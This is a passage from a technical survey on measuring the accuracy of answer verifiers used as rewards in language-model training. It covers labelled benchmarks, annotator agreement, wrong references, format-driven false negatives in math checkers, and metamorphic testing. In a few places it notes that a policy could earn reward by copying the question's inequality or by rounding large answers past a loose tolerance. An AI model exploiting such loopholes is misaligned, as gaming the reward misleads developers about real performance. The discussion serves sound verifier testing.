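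However, some of the recorded errors may be mistakes in the labels. The paper prints four outputs on which a gpt-oss judge and the human label disagree. In one, the reference answer gives a lower bound of (1 + √5)/2 for a quantity, and the output gives √((3 + √5)/2). The judge squared the first expression, found the two equal and accepted the output. The algebra is right, but the output is labelled incorrect. In another, the reference answer is "yellow", and the output states only that yellow is possible but not stated. The judge rejected this output, but it is labelled correct, which is debatable at best.

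Four hand-picked cases are too few to estimate how common such labels are. If the best judges disagree with the labels on only 4% of outputs, though, even a 1% labelling error rate would account for a good part of that disagreement. The easiest remedy is to have someone recheck every item on which a strong judge disagrees with the label, and to do this for all the verifiers being compared so that none is favoured.

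Even with these flaws, scores on the standard set roughly tracked results in training. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using math-verify or one of four judges as the verifier. The two judges that scored 92% or more on VerifyBench produced clear gains, while weaker ones sometimes made the policy worse. In a second experiment, judges filtered solutions for ordinary fine-tuning, and gpt-oss-20b again gave better results than the much less accurate Llama-3.1-8B. These experiments can't show whether a difference of two or three points matters, because they tested few judges and the gaps in accuracy between them were large.

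### The other VerifyBench

Xuzhao Li, Xuchen Li and colleagues (2026) published a separate benchmark, also called *VerifyBench*, at AAAI-26. It has 3,989 questions of university or competition level in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B wrote one output for each question. The outputs averaged 4,553 tokens, and 45% were correct. The benchmark keeps that model's natural proportion of correct answers, but it can't be used to measure separation between correct and incorrect outputs to the same prompt, and it covers only one model's way of writing.

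The team also varied what the verifier received (the whole output or only the boxed answer) and how much it could write (8 tokens or about 4,000). With whole outputs and an 8-token limit, the Qwen3 judges returned no valid verdicts because they reason before they answer. When the limit was about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B reached 91.1% overall accuracy, the highest in that condition. A labelled test therefore has to give the verifier the same kind of input and token limit as in training.

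Accuracy was sometimes high even when recall was poor. With whole outputs and the longer limit, xVerify-8B-I was 96.3% accurate in chemistry and marked 96.5% of the correct outputs as correct. In mathematics it was 81.6% accurate but marked only 55.8% of the correct outputs as correct.

### Who supplies the truth

Human annotators need rules for borderline cases. Li and colleagues told their annotators to accept both "NaCl" and "sodium chloride", and to mark an output wrong if it derived the right result but then stated a different final answer. Two people annotated each item and a third reviewed it. Annotators took difficult cases to the team that wrote the guidelines, and that team recorded representative examples for everyone. As a check, two annotators repeated the work for 800 of the questions.

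Agreement between annotators is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Li and colleagues report agreement scores of 0.88 to 0.92. If 0.90 were raw agreement on a set with 45% correct outputs, p_e would be 0.505 and kappa only about 0.80, so it helps to state which measure is being reported. Agreement should also be calculated from the labels annotators gave before discussing the item.

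Because human labels are expensive, many researchers use a language model instead. This is reasonable if they check the model's labels against human judgments. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o label 8,000 outputs, 2,000 from each of four mathematics datasets. Two people then judged 50 outputs from each dataset. Kappa between GPT-4o and the people averaged 0.933 and the F1 score was 0.983, which together imply about five disagreements in 200 outputs.

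That is good enough to trust the finding that rule-based checkers miss about 14% of correct outputs, but too coarse to measure error rates of around 1%. A random sample of 200 also consists mostly of easy cases, while a verifier's measured error rate depends on the cases where it disagrees with the annotator, so those cases are worth a separate human check.

Having a model label each output twice, and people check only the disagreements, takes less human work. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label every output under two different prompts. People then checked the training data only for the harder mathematics problems and for outputs where the two rounds disagreed, but they labelled all of the test data. Labelling the whole test set by hand is sensible because a model can make the same mistake in both rounds.

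Using different models helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 paper by Kohli in which the verdicts of nine leading models used as judges gave only about as much information as two independent votes. The problem is worst when the verifier being tested is related to the model that supplied the labels, because errors they share will count as correct verdicts.

### When the reference answer is wrong

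If the reference is wrong, a verifier can label an output incorrectly even when it compares the two perfectly. Improving the verifier will not fix this, because the error is in the data.

Most labelled sets can't reveal wrong reference answers. Yan and colleagues instructed their model judges to rely only on the reference and not to work out the answer themselves. Annotators who follow a similar rule will mark a correct answer as incorrect whenever the reference is wrong, and so will the verifier. If 5% of references are wrong, a verifier with a measured J of 1 will reject roughly 5% of truly correct outputs. Model judges offer little protection because they depend heavily on the reference. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on VerifyBench fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

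Measured rates of faulty references and labels vary widely. Gupta and Joshi collect several from earlier work:

- 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, were wrong.
- About 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on steps of mathematical reasoning, were wrong.
- In a sample of questions that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

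They also describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang (2026), who used a model's supposedly wrong answers as false references. But 16.4% of these answers were correct and had been marked wrong because the stored answer was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

To find errors in the reference answers, someone has to solve a sample of the problems without seeing those answers. It is good to start with questions on which several strong models agree with one another and contradict the reference. It also helps to record two labels for each output, whether it matches the reference and whether it is true, because the first is needed to test the verifier and the second to test the whole reward.

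Problems with many valid answers need a further check. For *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad-level combinatorics, reviewers check whether the stored construction satisfies the original problem, and whether the verifier rejects plausible but invalid constructions and accepts any valid construction rather than only the stored one.

### Holding the set back

People who write a verifier's rules should not see the labelled set used to test it. Once a developer has read an error and fixed the rule that caused it, retesting on that item can only confirm that the fix works. The usual solution is to split the set in two, one part for development and one for a final test. All outputs for a prompt should go in the same part, because they aren't independent tests.

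Besides an ordinary test set, Chen and colleagues built a second one from seven datasets that the training data did not include, with some outputs from four new models. The smallest version of their verifier, xVerify-0.5B-I, scored 96.9% on the first set and 95.5% on the second, which suggested that it would handle unfamiliar material well. But it scored lower on other teams' benchmarks, with about 89% on the one by Li and colleagues and 82.5% on the standard set by Yan and colleagues.

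The drop has several possible causes, because the benchmarks differ in their questions and mix of answer types. But Chen and colleagues used the same annotation process and the same method of generating extra examples for their training data and both test sets, and outside benchmarks share neither. Where possible, a different team should build the final test.

### Accuracy figures from training projects

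Some recent training projects have audited their own verifiers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, the researchers first wrote tests for the checking programs by hand, then abandoned them and audited real outputs instead. One author judged 101 accepted and 76 rejected outputs and traced no error to a faulty checker. By the rule of three, the rate of misjudged outputs could still be as high as about 3% among those accepted and 4% among those rejected.

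*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a larger audit, in which a verifier judged whether outputs were computationally equivalent to reference outputs. In 1,200 cases, the verifier accepted three invalid outputs and rejected six valid ones. Two annotators re-judged 200 cases without seeing the original labels or the verdicts, which prevents the anchoring that provisional labels can cause. All six wrongly rejected outputs described a surface correctly but divided it into a different mesh, so the error rate could be far higher than nine in 1,200 on a training set consisting mostly of such surfaces.

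When a model judge scores an output against a list of criteria, its measured accuracy depends on whether you count individual criteria or whole samples. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the trained judge matched the labels on 95.0% of individual criteria but on only 87.3% of whole samples, because one mistaken criterion makes the whole sample count as wrong. The labels came from a vote among several leading models, so both figures measure agreement with that vote.

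Developers can also assess a reward model by its effect on training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and model-based verifiers for science and mathematics. For tasks without a checkable answer, it describes a reward model that compares responses and a second model that penalises verdicts reached through bad reasoning. Adding the second model improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark over 200 training steps. A comparison like this shows that a change helped, but it doesn't measure the false-positive or false-negative rate.

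## Why are correct answers rejected over their format, and how often?

Rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, usually because of how the answer is written. The checker has to extract the answer from the output, normalise it and compare it with the reference. If it does more than compare characters, it must also parse the answer, turning text such as `\frac{1}{2}` into a mathematical object. If any of these steps fails, a correct answer normally gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong one.

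Real checkers rejected every answer in the next table. The examples come from two comparisons of checkers, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) and *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026).

| Stage | What the model wrote | Intended value | Why the checker rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars` | 5 | It searched only for a fixed closing sentence |
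| Normalisation | `\left(\dfrac{1}{2}\right)` | 1/2 | Its clean-up rules left the brackets in place |
| Parsing | `(- \infty, -14) \cup (-3, \infty)` | a union of two intervals | It had no rule for intervals |
| Comparison | `0.333333` | 1/3 | It made no allowance for rounding |
| Comparison | `2\sqrt{2}` | √8 | It compared characters |

### Extraction

Extraction fails when the model puts its answer somewhere the program doesn't search. Hugging Face's leaderboard required the wording "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Each prompt included five worked examples of this format, but many models ended their outputs differently, so the evaluator found no answer.

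Loosening the extraction rule can raise or lower the number of answers marked correct. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three rules to the same set of outputs. The strict rule, which required a marker of four hash signs, yielded 1,159 correct answers. Taking the last number in the output raised the count to 1,192, because some outputs continued after the marker or gave the final value later. A third, looser set of patterns yielded only 720, because it also matched intermediate arithmetic.

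Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek and at first scored the last option mentioned anywhere in the output. If a model chose the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong, the scorer graded a letter from the explanation instead. This penalized longer answers and, on one test, gave their fine-tuned model a spurious lead of 29.8 points.

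How often extraction fails depends on how consistently the model follows the requested format, which can vary between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and the three models left out the requested answer line in 3%, 10% and 41% of outputs. A checker that required that line would have had a very different false-negative rate for each model.

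Some developers may want to reject answers that ignore the requested format. Rejecting an answer with the right content for this reason is a false negative only if "correct" means that the final answer is right, regardless of format.

### Normalisation and parsing

Normalisation rules cover only the variations that programmers anticipated. The LaTeX commands `\dfrac` and `\frac` produce the same fraction at different sizes, so a program can replace one with the other. The scorer that rejected `\left(\dfrac{1}{2}\right)` made this replacement and removed `\left` and `\right`, but the result, `(\frac{1}{2})`, still doesn't match `\frac{1}{2}` character for character.

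Units and percent signs are harder to handle because the correct treatment depends on the question. Deleting the sign from 50% gives 50, which is right if the reference is 50 and wrong if it is 0.5. Deleting a degree sign is usually harmless, but deleting the units from "3 hours" and "180 minutes", an example from Huang and colleagues, turns two equal durations into the unequal numbers 3 and 180.

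Parsing fails on answers that are more than a single number or expression. The leaderboard's evaluator used SymPy, a computer algebra library, and could not parse a matrix, a union of intervals or "100%". Some strings are also ambiguous, such as (1, 2), which can be a point or an open interval.

Bad parsing can also produce false positives. The evaluator reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0. If it treated references the same way, any two equations ending in "= 0" would match. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes adding normalisations to math-verify, the Hugging Face checker, to reduce false negatives, and fixing false positives that arose when the program converted answers into the wrong type of SymPy object.

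### Comparison

A computer algebra program can recognise that 2√2 equals √8 by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the difference to zero. It still needs extra rules to match `k = 1` with 1, or {1} ∪ {1, 4} with {1, 4}.

Huang and colleagues present two correct answers that show the limits of such rules. In one, the reference is `C_n^4`, the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the model wrote the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A program can't interpret C as "choose" without a rule for this notation. In the other, the reference is π/4 and the model answered 45°. These are the same angle, but as plain numbers they are about 0.785 and 45. A person would know from the question that the answer is an angle, but rule-based checkers usually receive only the answer and the reference.

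Checking for algebraic equality can also accept wrong answers. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* counts x² − 2x + 1 as a correct answer that string comparison missed, because it equals the reference, (x − 1)². That is reasonable for most questions, but not for one that asks the student to factorise.

### Rescoring a leaderboard

In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models submitted to its Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's math test has 1,324 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Replacing the old evaluator with math-verify raised scores by 4.66 percentage points on average, or about 61 problems per model.

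The gains varied widely between model families. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in boxes that the old evaluator couldn't read. The largest gains by subject were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), which Hugging Face attributes to better handling of sets and matrices. Some models gained nearly 90 points on these subjects.

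The 4.66 points are a share of all outputs, not just the correct ones, so they are not a false-negative rate. For the model families with the largest gains, one can estimate that rate from the ratio of old to new scores. If the new verdicts are right, the old evaluator rejected half of the correct answers from a model whose score doubled, and two-thirds from one whose score tripled.

Hugging Face was testing its own tool and reports no human labels, so some of the gain could come from the tool accepting more wrong answers. This is unlikely to explain much of the gain, because Huang and colleagues measured the same checker's precision at about 99% or higher on mathematics.

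### Three scorers on identical outputs

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* separates extraction from comparison more cleanly. It uses outputs from two Qwen3 models, eight per problem, on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and two years of AIME, an American math competition. The models were told to begin the last line with "Answer:", but they had learned in earlier training to put the final answer in a box.

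The first scorer searched the last 300 characters for "Answer:" and compared strings after some clean-up. The second also accepted a boxed answer if it found no "Answer:" line. The third was math-verify. The table gives the percentage of outputs that each scorer accepted.

| Model and test | "Answer:" line only | Boxed answers too | Math-verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
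| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 65.42 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 2.08 | 76.67 | 80.00 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 68.75 | 70.42 |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, finding the boxed answers adds 59.6 points and switching to math-verify adds another 18.2. The post attributes the second gain to recognising equivalent expressions, but math-verify also has its own extraction rules, so part of the gain may come from extraction.

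The AIME results suggest that equivalence accounts for most of it. Every AIME answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so there are few other ways to write it, and switching to math-verify adds only 1.3 to 3.3 points there. The string-comparing script came with the *DAPO* training data, whose answers are also all integers. It suited that data but became unreliable when people used it on problems with fractions and roots.

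An earlier post by Sang, Xu and colleagues, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, describes the extraction problem in four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. With the same "Answer:" instruction, the models scored between 20 and more than 40 points below their published MATH-500 results. These gaps apply to the models as released, since further training can change how a model formats its answers.

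### What the rejected answers look like

The *TinyV* audit of 226,000 rejected outputs is the most detailed study of the causes. Xu and colleagues counted an output as a false negative only if two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, both judged it correct. They then checked 200 of these by hand and agreed with the models on all but one, which was missing part of its solution.

This check shows that few wrong answers were counted as false negatives. It doesn't show how many correct answers the two models missed, so the true share could be above 38.5%. The audit covered only outputs with a boxed answer, so it leaves out failures like those of the "Answer:" scorer.

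Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven classes with 31 subtypes. The table gives one of their examples for each class.

| Class | Reference | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Sets and lists | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
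| Choice of symbols | … + πk | … + nπ |

Language was the most common class, followed by formatting and notation. A case counts as "language" when the reference or the answer contains ordinary words, as in the example about participants. Better algebraic checking can't fix these cases. Grok-3-mini assigned the classes automatically, so their ranking is less certain than the total.

Some of the examples are debatable. One pairs a reference of 1.27% with an answer of 1.3%, which is correct only if the question allows that much rounding.

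Of the 95,000 prompts with at least one rejected output, 40,000 (42.1%) had at least one correct output rejected. In CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected outputs were correct.

### Harder problems and stronger models

Huang and colleagues measured recall directly, using labels from GPT-4o. The next table gives the percentage of correct outputs that each of three rule-based checkers accepted. All the outputs came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model that reasons at length. The first four datasets cover mathematics and the last covers general science.

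| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Hugging Face (math-verify) | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

The paper's headline figure of 86% average recall matches the mean of the four mathematics scores for VERL, which relies mainly on string matching. The other two checkers parse LaTeX and average 92% to 93%, so 86% understates the recall of that kind of checker. Even the higher figures may overstate how well the checkers perform, because the four mathematics datasets are a relatively easy setting, according to the first version of the paper. Their answers are short and were mostly chosen to be checkable by rules.

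Recall is lowest on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the mathematics datasets. It is also lower for stronger models, probably because recall counts only correct answers, and stronger models solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

Suppose a test has 800 problems whose answers are plain numbers and 200 whose answers are long expressions. The checker accepts 98% of correct numbers and 70% of correct expressions. A weak model solves 640 of the number problems and 20 of the expression problems, so the checker accepts about 641 of its 660 correct outputs, a recall of 97%. A strong model solves 760 number problems and 160 expression problems, and the checker accepts about 857 of its 920 correct outputs, a recall of 93%. Recall is four points lower for the strong model, although the checker is the same and both models write their answers in the same way.

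A policy that improves during training would lower the checker's recall for the same reason. Stronger models may also write answers in less standard forms, which would lower recall further. Comparing recall only on problems that both models solve would help separate the two effects.

### Science

The low recall on WebInstruct-Verified is probably due more to rules written for mathematics, which don't cover the dataset's more varied answers, than to labeling errors. In the current version of the paper, two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels, 200 from each dataset. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.91 on the science questions, only slightly below the overall 0.93.

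Results on mathematics also don't show which checker is best for science. Qwen-Math and math-verify are nearly tied on the four mathematics datasets but 11 points apart on WebInstruct-Verified.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes grading with rules only for mathematics questions with numerical or symbolic answers, and with model judges for science questions. Format was still a problem, because the judges were often inconsistent about accepting a more precise answer when the reference was a rounded quantity such as 3.5 m/s.

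### Other languages

Number formats differ between languages, and many checkers assume the English one. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (*Mind the Gap... or Not?*, 2025) studied a widely used scoring script for MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. The script deletes commas, takes the last number after a word such as "Answer", and removes trailing zeros after a full stop. If a French answer gives two thousand as 2.000, the script reduces it to 2. If the answer is written as 2 000, the script takes only 000.

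GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French under this script. Adjusting the script to read French number formats raised the French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty questions, including mistranslations, added another 8.4. The gap then shrank to 1.2 points, or three questions. More than half of the apparent weakness in French therefore came from the script misreading numbers, and most of the rest came from faulty questions.

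In Bengali, models sometimes wrote their answers in Bengali numerals. Peter and colleagues identify this as the main reason for the low scores from Google's Gemma models. Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 45.2% to 91.2% after all the corrections to the questions and the script.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a similar error in Greek, which also uses the full stop to separate thousands. Their scorer read 114.200 as 114.2 and wrongly rejected five of the six answers written in this form. It also deleted decimal commas, turning 3,5 into 35, so it could accept wrong answers too. The five rejections lowered the mathematics score by only 0.45 points out of 100, because the test had 1,100 questions. They noticed the error only when they reread the code before using it as a reward in reinforcement learning. No test in English would have exposed the error, and in training it would have penalised the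 model for writing numbers the Greek way.

### Comparing the figures

The published percentages vary so much partly because they have different denominators. The next table converts them to one measure, the share of correct outputs that the checker rejected. For the leaderboard, the Qwen3-8B outputs and French, an output counts as correct if the improved scorer accepted it. The *TinyV* figure is the estimate derived earlier from the paper's counts.

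| Outputs | Checker | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Four mathematics datasets (Huang and colleagues) | math-verify | 5–12% |
| Four mathematics datasets (Huang and colleagues) | VERL, mainly string matching | 8–22% |
| MATH-500 (reported by Gupta and Joshi) | a rule-based checker | 10.4% |
| Big-Math, boxed answers only (Xu and colleagues) | Prime Verifier, rule-based | about 10% or more |
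| GPT-5 on MGSM in French (Peter and colleagues) | script for English numbers | about 11% |
| Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 (*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*) | string matching, boxed answers found | about 19% |
| General science (Huang and colleagues) | three rule-based checkers | 42–65% |
| DeepSeek models on the leaderboard (Hugging Face) | fixed closing sentence required | nearly two-thirds |
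| Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 (*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation*) | string matching, "Answer:" line required | about 81% |

On mathematics, checkers that find the answer in the output usually reject between 5% and 20% of correct outputs. Those that parse the answer tend to reject fewer than those that compare strings. Rejection rates above 50% occur when the checker looks for the answer in the wrong place or is given answers outside the mathematics it was built for.

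The 38.5% from *TinyV* is the share of rejected answers that were actually correct. Measured the same way, the 19% for Qwen3-8B with boxed answers becomes 83% (728 of 874 rejections), mostly because the model solved nearly every problem, so there were only 146 wrong outputs to reject.

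## How can tolerance of format be tested without human labels?

Passing each reference answer back to the verifier tests only one way of writing it. A program can test many others by rewriting the answer without changing its value, for example from `\frac{1}{2}` to `\dfrac{1}{2}`. If the verifier rejects the new version, it has made a mistake, and no one has to label the new version to know this. The program can also change the value, for example from 1/2 to 1/3, to check whether the verifier accepts wrong answers.

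### Metamorphic testing

Software testers call this metamorphic testing. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it for programs whose results are hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal that from B to A, so a tester can swap the two ends and run the program again. If the distances differ, the program has a bug, but equal distances don't prove the program correct, because it may make the same mistake both ways.

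Researchers usually apply the technique to language models, for example by rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes. Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails* applies it to the verifier. Here g is the reference answer, T is a rewrite that preserves meaning, and V(g, x) is the verdict on an answer x. V(g, T(g)) should always be "correct", so any rejection is certain to be a false negative. If a rewrite T′ changes the meaning, any acceptance of T′(g) is certain to be a false positive. The tester therefore knows the right verdict in every case, whereas in the shortest-route test the tester knows only that two results should agree.

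The test checks only whether the verifier treats two ways of writing the same answer as equivalent, so it works even if the reference answer is wrong, but it can't detect that error.

### Xin's audit

Xin assembled 4,990 distinct reference answers. Of these, 2,990 came from the mathematics problem collections GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Only 0.1% of those were sets or intervals, so Xin generated another 2,000 answers in standard MATH forms to test the rarer kinds. A program then applied 43 transformations in 14 groups, such as whitespace and punctuation, square roots, and unreduced fractions. Four verifiers judged the results and produced 307,420 verdicts.

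Two of the verifiers were configurations of math-verify, the Hugging Face checker. One looked only for LaTeX and the other only for plain expressions such as 1/2. The other two verifiers were a string-cleaning script descended from the one used for *DeepSeekMath* and the cascade of exact, numerical and symbolic comparisons described earlier. The table covers the 31,266 pairs in which the rewritten answer is mathematically identical to the reference.

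| Verifier | Pairs it claims to handle | Accepted, of those pairs | No verdict, of those pairs | Accepted, of all 31,266 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String script | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% | 87% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 87% |
| math-verify, LaTeX only | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% | 80% |
| math-verify, plain expressions only | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% | 42% |

Without the generated answers, the two math-verify configurations rise to 84.1% and 57.5%, while the string script falls to 87.8%, just below the cascade at 88.3%. The top two therefore swap places, although Xin writes that the order is preserved.

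### The contract matrix

A script that compares short strings isn't meant to find an answer inside a box, so its rejection of `\boxed{5}` should not count as a bug. Xin therefore made a contract matrix, a table of which groups of rewrites each verifier is meant to handle, and counted failures only within those groups. The matrix excludes sets and unreduced fractions for the string script, and five groups for the plain-expression configuration.

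As a result, the published figures of 53.8% to 95.2% come from testing the verifiers on different sets of pairs, although Xin describes the inputs as identical. The last column of the table restores the excluded pairs, using rejection rates that Xin reports separately. With those pairs included, the string script no longer leads the cascade.

The contract-based figure is better for finding bugs. A developer about to start training needs the figure that also covers formats outside the contract, because a correct output that the verifier rejects loses its reward whether or not the verifier's programmers promised to handle its format. The formats that matter in training are those the prompt allows, so the developer should write the contract from the prompt.

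Xin also reported how often each verifier accepted several forms whose acceptability is a matter of convention, but did not count rejections of these forms as errors. The LaTeX configuration accepted every answer in scientific notation, while the plain-expression configuration and the string script accepted none. For answers with a unit at the end, the plain-expression configuration accepted half and the other two accepted all.

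Some rejections that look like clear errors are deliberate. According to Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* documentation, the checker accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects 1 < x < 2 when the reference is (1, 2). Otherwise, a policy asked to solve an inequality could earn the reward by copying the inequality from the question. Xu and colleagues counted a rejection of this kind as a false negative in the *TinyV* audit.

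### Two configurations of one library

The two math-verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 pairs. Xin rightly concludes that anyone publishing accuracy figures should always state the verifier's configuration. But the size of the disagreement is weak evidence about ordinary use of the library, because Xin's published rates imply that at least 45% of the disagreements involve forms that the plain-expression configuration isn't meant to handle.

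Xin also calls the LaTeX-only configuration the library's default, but Hugging Face's documentation says the default uses both extractors and recommends this for model outputs unless the developer controls their format. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment*, from a reinforcement learning framework, also applies both extractors to the model's answers. Each extractor can catch answers the other misses, so the combined checker probably accepts more correct rewrites than either configuration in the audit. Developers should run the test on the exact configuration they will train with.

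### Crashes and rejections

Xin ran each comparison in a separate process with a five-second limit. The cascade's failures were all crashes or timeouts, and they included all 634 rewritten sets and intervals and all 2,062 unreduced fractions.

Counting crashes separately from rejections helps a developer decide what to repair. The cascade needs a better parser, while the string script needs more rules. According to the published counts, the two programs fail on almost the same answers, though Xin concludes that they fail for opposite reasons. The cascade gave no verdict on 3,967 pairs, and the string script rejected about 4,080. On the pairs that both judged, they disagreed only 0.4% of the time, or on about 110 pairs. The cascade accepted every pair it judged, so the string script must have rejected those 110. Its other 3,970 or so rejections must be pairs on which the cascade gave no verdict.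 If the training code gives a crash a reward of 0, the two programs would give nearly identical rewards for these rewrites.

### How much whitespace matters

Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain-expression configuration's. Both rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop or a new line followed it. Xin concludes that the main problem is text cleaning, which is easy to fix, rather than the difficult parsing that earlier work had blamed.

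The 93.0% partly reflects the design of the test, however. Whitespace and punctuation supplied 15,704 of the 31,266 pairs, while sets and intervals supplied 634. The LaTeX configuration failed at about the same rate on both, 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation and 37.5% for sets and intervals. Whitespace and punctuation produced far more failures because there were about 25 times as many such pairs.

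The result may also depend on how the audit called the library. Hugging Face warns that the LaTeX extractor finds nothing unless the expression is inside a box or delimiters such as dollar signs. Xin prints the failed examples without delimiters and doesn't explain where the test code added them. If the code placed the full stop inside the delimiters, for example, the result might not apply to outputs that put it outside.

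Xin did not weight the rewrites by how often models produce them, so the audit can't estimate a false-negative rate in training. To get a rough estimate, a developer can count how often each form appears in the policy's outputs and calculate

estimated false-negative rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

where w is the share of correct outputs written in a given form and f is the verifier's failure rate on that form. If 2% of correct outputs end in a full stop and the verifier rejects 40% of those, the full stop adds 0.8 percentage points to the false-negative rate. Strictly, the shares should come from correct outputs only, which would require labels, but a script can count forms over all outputs as an approximation.

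The audit's confidence intervals are probably also too narrow. Xin calculated a Wilson interval for each rate as though every pair were independent, but many pairs are rewrites of the same reference answer. The audit also didn't include any training runs, so it can't show whether fixing these faults would improve a policy.

### A tolerance that grows with the answer

Xin also changed reference answers by one to test whether the verifiers would reject the resulting wrong answers. Three verifiers rejected all 1,287. The cascade rejected all those with a reference below 10,000 and accepted the rest.

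The cause is the numerical comparison, which accepts an answer if

|answer − reference| ≤ 10⁻⁴ × |reference|

This rule lets 0.33333 match 1/3. For a reference of 1,000 the permitted difference is 0.1, so the verifier rejects 1,001. For a reference of 10,000 the permitted difference is 1, so it accepts 10,001. For a reference of one million, it accepts anything within 100. Rounding a number to five significant figures changes it by at most one part in 20,000, so a policy that rounded every large answer this way would always pass.

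The cascade's overall false-positive rate on this test was 16.0%, but that is just the share of references that were large (206 of 1,287). On AIME problems, whose answers never exceed 999, the same verifier's rate would be zero. A test set therefore needs references of very different sizes.

The same rule appears in software that people use for training. ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.utils.math_eval_utils*, from another reinforcement-learning framework, compares numbers with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴. The code also has other faults that small changes of meaning would expose:

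- To allow for percentages, it accepts the reference multiplied or divided by 100. If the reference is 0.5, an answer of 50 passes, whatever the question.
- It compares intervals by their endpoints and ignores the type of bracket, so [0, 1] passes for [0, 1).
- It extracts the reference in the same way as the model's answer. If a reference of 1/2 is stored without a box or an introductory phrase, the program keeps only the last number, 2. It then accepts a boxed 2 and rejects a boxed 1/2.

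The last fault shows why the test should run the whole reward function, including extraction, on answers placed where the policy would put them.

### A test table for one reference answer

Suppose a question asks for the probability of drawing a red ball from a bag of three red balls and one blue one, and the prompt asks for the final answer in a box. The reference answer is `\frac{3}{4}`. The next table lists answers to test and the verdict a sound verifier should return for each.

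| Answer in the box | Expected verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| `\frac{3}{4}` | accept | the reference against itself |
| `\frac{3}{4}.` | accept | punctuation |
| `\dfrac{3}{4}` | accept | a different LaTeX command |
| `\left(\frac{3}{4}\right)` | accept | redundant brackets |
| `3/4` | accept | plain notation |
| `0.75` | accept | an exact decimal |
| `\frac{4}{3}` | reject | numerator and denominator swapped |
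| `-\frac{3}{4}` | reject | a change of sign |
| `0.76` | reject | a tolerance that is too wide |
| `4` | reject | extraction of the last number only |
| `75` | reject | a missing percent sign |
| `\frac{3}{4}, \frac{1}{4}` | reject | two answers offered at once |
| `75\%` | accept, unless the prompt asks for a fraction or decimal | percentages |
| `\frac{6}{8}` | accept, unless the prompt asks for lowest terms | unreduced fractions |
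| `1 - \frac{1}{4}` | accept, unless the prompt asks for a simplified answer | unfinished arithmetic |
| `three quarters` | accept, unless the prompt asks for a numeral | words |

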